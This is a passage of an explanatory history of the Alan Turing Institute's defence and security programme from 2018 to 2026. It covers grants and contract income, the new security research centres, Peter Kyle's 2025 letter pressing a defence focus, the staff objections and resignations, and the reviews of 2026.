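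This probably made little immediate difference to the defence programme, which was already using machine learning. Hankin, who appeared alongside Briers, worried that AI and cyber-security specialists would work in isolation from each other. Briers replied that the institute was bringing the two groups together and accepted responsibility for continuing to do so.

In 2018 the institute also grew from five universities to thirteen. Leeds had announced in November 2017 that it would join, and the University of Birmingham's *Data Science, AI and the Turing Institute* refers to a partnership by June 2018. In slides presented at Exeter, Wilson proposed appointing academics as Turing Fellows to lead joint projects, providing some initial money and seeking outside funding. The institute already had 145 such fellows. The expansion gave the defence programme more academics to draw on. Leeds, for example,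 had researchers in political violence and expected its partnership to help people interested in extremism take part in Data Study Groups.

The largest new grants were for civilian research. On 19 December 2018 (University of Southampton, *£48 million funding boost to spearhead new research*, 2018), UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that had absorbed EPSRC that year, announced £48 million for two programmes. According to the University of Oxford's *New data science and AI research project after £48 million government funding*, one programme received £39.3 million for engineering and urban planning, health, the sciences, and criminal justice. The other received £9.2 million for a five-year project with the British Library on the human effects of the industrial revolution.

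The larger award alone nearly matched the £42 million with which the government had founded the institute. Defence was not one of the award's priorities, and the MOD was not among the departments named as taking part or likely to benefit. The nearest subject was criminal justice, which included preventing crime and involved the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice. The defence programme's share of the institute's spending cannot be calculated without a budget for the programme, but the award shows that UKRI's priorities for the institute in December 2018 were in other fields.

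### Shared researchers

The defence programme was therefore separate from the UKRI grants, but it shared people with the rest of the institute. Guo kept his post at Warwick, and Wilson worked on the conflict model while running the whole institute. The University Defence Research Collaboration's *Data Science, Signal Processing and Defence* (2017) is the timetable for a joint meeting at the institute in November 2017. Briers opened the meeting, and three people listed as institute researchers gave talks: Adrià Gascón on analysing data while preserving privacy, Jared Tanner on filling in missing data, and Jon Crowcroft on telling automated social media accounts from human ones. Their talks show that Briers could call on people who also worked on civilian problems, but not that the programme was paying for their work.

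Shared staff made it harder to do secret work. When a member of the Lords committee asked whether AI researchers should undergo security vetting, Briers said that some applications would almost certainly require it, but that vetting most of the research community was impractical. He preferred guidelines and ethical principles on what to publish. The conflict project needed no such restrictions because its researchers used open data and published their methods. Any classified projects the partners had would not have appeared in Wilson's slides or in the notice for Briers's talk.

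### The Cranfield appointment

One purpose of Briers's joint appointment at Cranfield University in May 2019 was to train more people. Jacob quoted Mark Richardson, Cranfield's pro-vice-chancellor for defence and security, as saying that there was a national and international shortage of data science and AI skills, which Richardson hoped the partnership would help to reduce. Cranfield already taught master's courses in subjects such as military operational research. Briers hoped to work on cyber-security, modern slavery and national security.

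Access to the secure site at Shrivenham was probably part of the appointment's attraction, though Jacob did not give it as a reason. Briers had already told the Lords that some work would need vetted staff, and Shrivenham suited such work better than the British Library did. Neither institution announced any secret research at Shrivenham.

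## How the founding arrangement changed, 2020 to 2026

In 2019 the defence and security programme was a small part of a mostly civilian institute. It then gained partners, research centres and a new director, and in 2025 the government asked the whole institute to reorganise around defence.

### New partners and centres

In June 2022 the institute opened the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). According to techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022), the centre was to inform British security policy with research from several disciplines. Its first publication was about disinformation in Russia's war in Ukraine. The research areas of 2017 had been mainly technical, whereas CETaS wrote for policymakers.

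A month later Dstl and the institute launched a centre for research on AI itself. They first called it the Defence Centre for AI Research and later the AI Research Centre for Defence. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) gave no budget but named the MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser as the source of the money. Dstl expected the centre to create at least five to eight academic posts.

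The centre's subjects included war games, managing several sensors at once, the limits of AI models, and training models without vast amounts of data. Training with less data matters to armed forces because they may have only a few pictures of a new enemy vehicle, for example. The centre also covered ethics more broadly than in 2017, when the subject was limited to data privacy and trust. Dstl expected many of the results to be useful in the wider economy but did not require this, whereas in 2015 GCHQ had limited its joint research to methods with open or commercial uses.

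MI5 made its partnership with the institute public that summer, partly so that it could contribute more openly to the development of AI in Britain, ITPro reported. The programme now had publicly acknowledged partners in domestic security, signals intelligence and the armed forces.

The institute has since added an AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre. It was also a founding member of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, in which companies, universities and government work together on AI-related threats, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025).

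### Tim Watson and the three grand challenges

Tim Watson succeeded Mark Briers as programme director in January 2022. Like Briers, Watson held another post at the same time, as director of a cyber-security centre.

In March 2023 the institute published a new strategy, Turing 2.0, built around three "grand challenges": health, the environment and sustainability, and defence and national security. Five years earlier, security had been one of eight challenges, illustrated by a single project. Sims reported that Watson took charge of the defence challenge as director of science and innovation. By the 2024–25 annual report, the heads of health and environmental research were "mission directors" and only Watson still had the broader title. The report contains no explanation for the difference, which may mean little.

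### The £100 million grant and government contracts

In March 2024 the government announced £100 million for the institute over five years. This was £20 million a year, compared with £8.4 million a year from the founding award, before adjusting for inflation. UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* lists the same three subjects as the strategy. Defence was now a declared purpose of the institute's main public grant, which it had not been in 2014 or in UKRI's large award of December 2018.

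Income from government contracts was growing too. A public body uses a grant to support an organisation's research, and a contract to pay for a particular piece of work. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the institute gives these figures in millions of pounds, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Year to 31 March | Government contracts | Government grants | Total income | Contracts as share of total |
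|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.86 | 18.95 | 37.27 | 8% |
| 2022 | 2.67 | 34.97 | 51.07 | 5% |
| 2023 | 5.63 | 32.13 | 52.45 | 11% |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 21.87 | 45.04 | 20% |
| 2025 | 12.94 | 24.16 | 48.97 | 26% |

Contract income rose four and a half times in four years. The Commission does not divide the figure by department, and the institute also worked for civilian parts of government, so the total cannot all be counted as defence income. In spring 2025, for example, the government commissioned a six-week project in which researchers built a small language model to answer questions about health. Defence income could also be higher than the contract figure, since the MOD or the agencies could have paid for some work through grants.

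The timing suggests that defence contributed to the growth. Contract income fell slightly in 2021–22 and then doubled in 2022–23, when both new centres opened and the MOD began paying for one of them. But a contract with a health or transport body could also have begun that year.

The institute also needed the money. Its spending exceeded its income by about £8 million in 2023–24 and £9 million in 2024–25. Deficits like these make it harder for an institute to refuse a large customer, or a minister who influences its main grant.

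### The 2023 review and the smaller research programme

The independent panel that reviewed the institute in 2023 was concerned about its funding as well as its governance. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* reported that the panel thought the institute needed "core" funding over several years to act as a national institute. Core funding supports the institution itself and is not tied to a single customer's project. Without enough of it, serving the country as a whole may conflict with doing what the largest outside funders will pay for, whether the funder is a defence body, an engineering charity or a drug company.

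The panel also found that financial oversight was too weak to give assurance about how the institute spent all its public money. It added that some academics thought the institute did not represent the whole field. The £100 million grant partly met the request for core funding. In February 2024, the institute's members replaced the founding agreement, which the panel had criticised, with new articles of association and a new joint venture agreement.

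EPSRC attached conditions to its funding after the review, and the institute began to concentrate on fewer projects. In 2024–25 it examined more than 100 projects and decided to close, complete or spin out 78 of them. Jean Innes, the chief executive since 2023, wrote in the annual report that these decisions did not reflect on the quality of the work.

Innes described the project review as work of the financial year that ended in March 2025, and traced it to the board's strategy and EPSRC's conditions. The institute was therefore already cutting its programme when Kyle, the technology secretary, sent a letter in July 2025, but it was narrowing its work to three subjects, not to defence alone. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* attributed the loss of the 78 projects to Kyle's letter, but the dates are evidence against this.

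### Kyle's letter of July 2025

Kyle wrote to Douglas Gurr, the institute's chair, that defence and national security projects "should form a core" of its activities, according to UKTN (2025). He wanted closer relations with the security, defence and intelligence communities. He also wrote that the institute's other work "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus and strengthen the UK's "sovereign AI capabilities", meaning AI that the country can develop or control for itself.

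The government gave several reasons. Kyle wanted the institute to do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do. His department told BusinessCloud that taxpayers should get value for money and the greatest possible effect. In September 2025 the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that the institute had made progress but still had to move from a broad portfolio to a more focused model (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025)).

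Most of these are reasons for doing fewer things, not for favouring defence in particular. The institute's forecasting project with the Met Office and its computer models of patients' hearts also depended on partners and data that a single university might struggle to assemble. The argument about sovereign capability applies more specifically to defence, because a government has good reason to want control over the AI its armed forces and intelligence agencies use. The institute's existing strengths were also a consideration, since it had worked with these partners for years.

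The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went further than Kyle. In a report that July, it argued that the institute had spread its work across too many areas and had ignored defence and national security. The think tank wanted a new board and a chief executive with defence experience. The first criticism resembles the government's, but the second is hard to accept because the institute had been running a defence programme for eight years and had opened two centres in the field in 2022.

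### Staff objections and the institute's reply

Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding unless it did more defence research, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). BusinessCloud presented the warning as fact and said £100 million was at risk.

Staff also complained to the Charity Commission, accusing the institute's leaders of misusing public funds and failing to deliver its mission. These complaints were about management, not military research, although the alleged threat to funding clearly worried some employees. The academic criticism in the 2023 review was also not about military research, but about whom the institute represented.

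That autumn, a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would stop a new cyber-defence programme from taking money from the institute's other AI research. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government in November that the programme belonged to one of three grand challenges. She named the other two but did not promise to protect their funding (Parallel Parliament).

Innes and Gurr had answered Kyle publicly on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, which they called a duty at a time of national need. They also agreed to build closer relations with those communities at executive and board level. They intended to continue work on health and the environment where it served the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. This fell short of Kyle's request that the other work support the defence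 focus.

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. The Guardian's *Head of UK's beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* (2025) reported that it followed a staff revolt and government demands for change. The board asked Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore in the Royal Air Force, to advise on how the institute could best support the government's ambitions in defence and intelligence.

Before Crawford reported, the institute announced a new mission to defend critical national infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, against cyber-attacks. One of its tools, Smoke and Mirrors, convincingly imitates the computers that control an industrial site, so malicious software placed inside behaves as though it had reached a real power station. The tool reports how the software tried to interfere with the machinery, so that engineers can fix weaknesses. A researcher at the National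 Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, endorsed the mission. The work is a more practical version of "securing cyberspace", one of the areas of joint interest in 2017, and is useful to civilian companies as well as to the state.

### Press accounts of the founding

The refocusing also produced a misleading account of the institute's origins. In August 2025 Times Higher Education reported that the institute "was established in 2015 to focus on AI" in areas including the environment and health, as well as defence and security. Three weeks later, the magazine's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) described the institute's work since 2015 as covering areas including the environment and health, and did not mention defence.

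The founding record does not support the August version. GCHQ had good reason to mention a defence purpose, but in 2015 it described the institute as the national institute for "data sciences". Gurr gave the same account in the institute's 2023 strategy, which treated AI as a later addition (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). The founding documents of 2013 to 2015 included no role for defence.

The August description matches the three grand challenges of 2023 almost exactly, so the reporter probably applied the current strategy to the institute's beginnings. The mistake is understandable because GCHQ became a partner within weeks of the opening, but that early partnership does not make defence and security a founding purpose.

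### George Williamson and the reviews of 2026

In February 2026 the institute named George Williamson as its next chief executive. He had been running His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), which develops specialist technology for national security, defence and law enforcement. HMGCC worked almost entirely in secret for much of its history but has recently shared more of its problems with companies and universities. The institute's first director had come from Microsoft. Williamson had a defence background, which the partners had needed in 2017 for the director of one programme.

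UKRI published an independent midterm review in April, before Williamson started. The panel found scientific excellence and valuable work, but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory" (UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*). It recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". This went beyond the institute's reply to Kyle, which had kept health and the environment as separate areas of work.

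The panel also wanted the institute to restore outside scientific advice, choose projects by clearer methods, and agree a value-for-money framework with EPSRC. It recommended that important stakeholders be represented on the board. UKRI did not name them, but if they include the MOD or the intelligence agencies, those bodies would gain a formal role in governing the institute, which they did not have at its foundation. Gurr had left a week earlier to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*, so the institute was changing its chair and its chief executive at the same time. UKRI asked for a plan by September, which it would then have independently assessed.

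In October Williamson said that the institute's main focus would be "national resilience", from protecting critical systems to detecting disinformation backed by foreign states (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He argued that Britain should not depend solely on AI that it could not inspect or that others could switch off, and named healthcare and defence among the fields at risk. Resilience is broader than defence, so some health and environmental research could continue under it. However, the institute would have to justify that research by its contribution to national security or resilience, which it did not have to do in 2015.

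On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money. This was a more favourable judgement than April's, though progress does not mean that value for money had become satisfactory.
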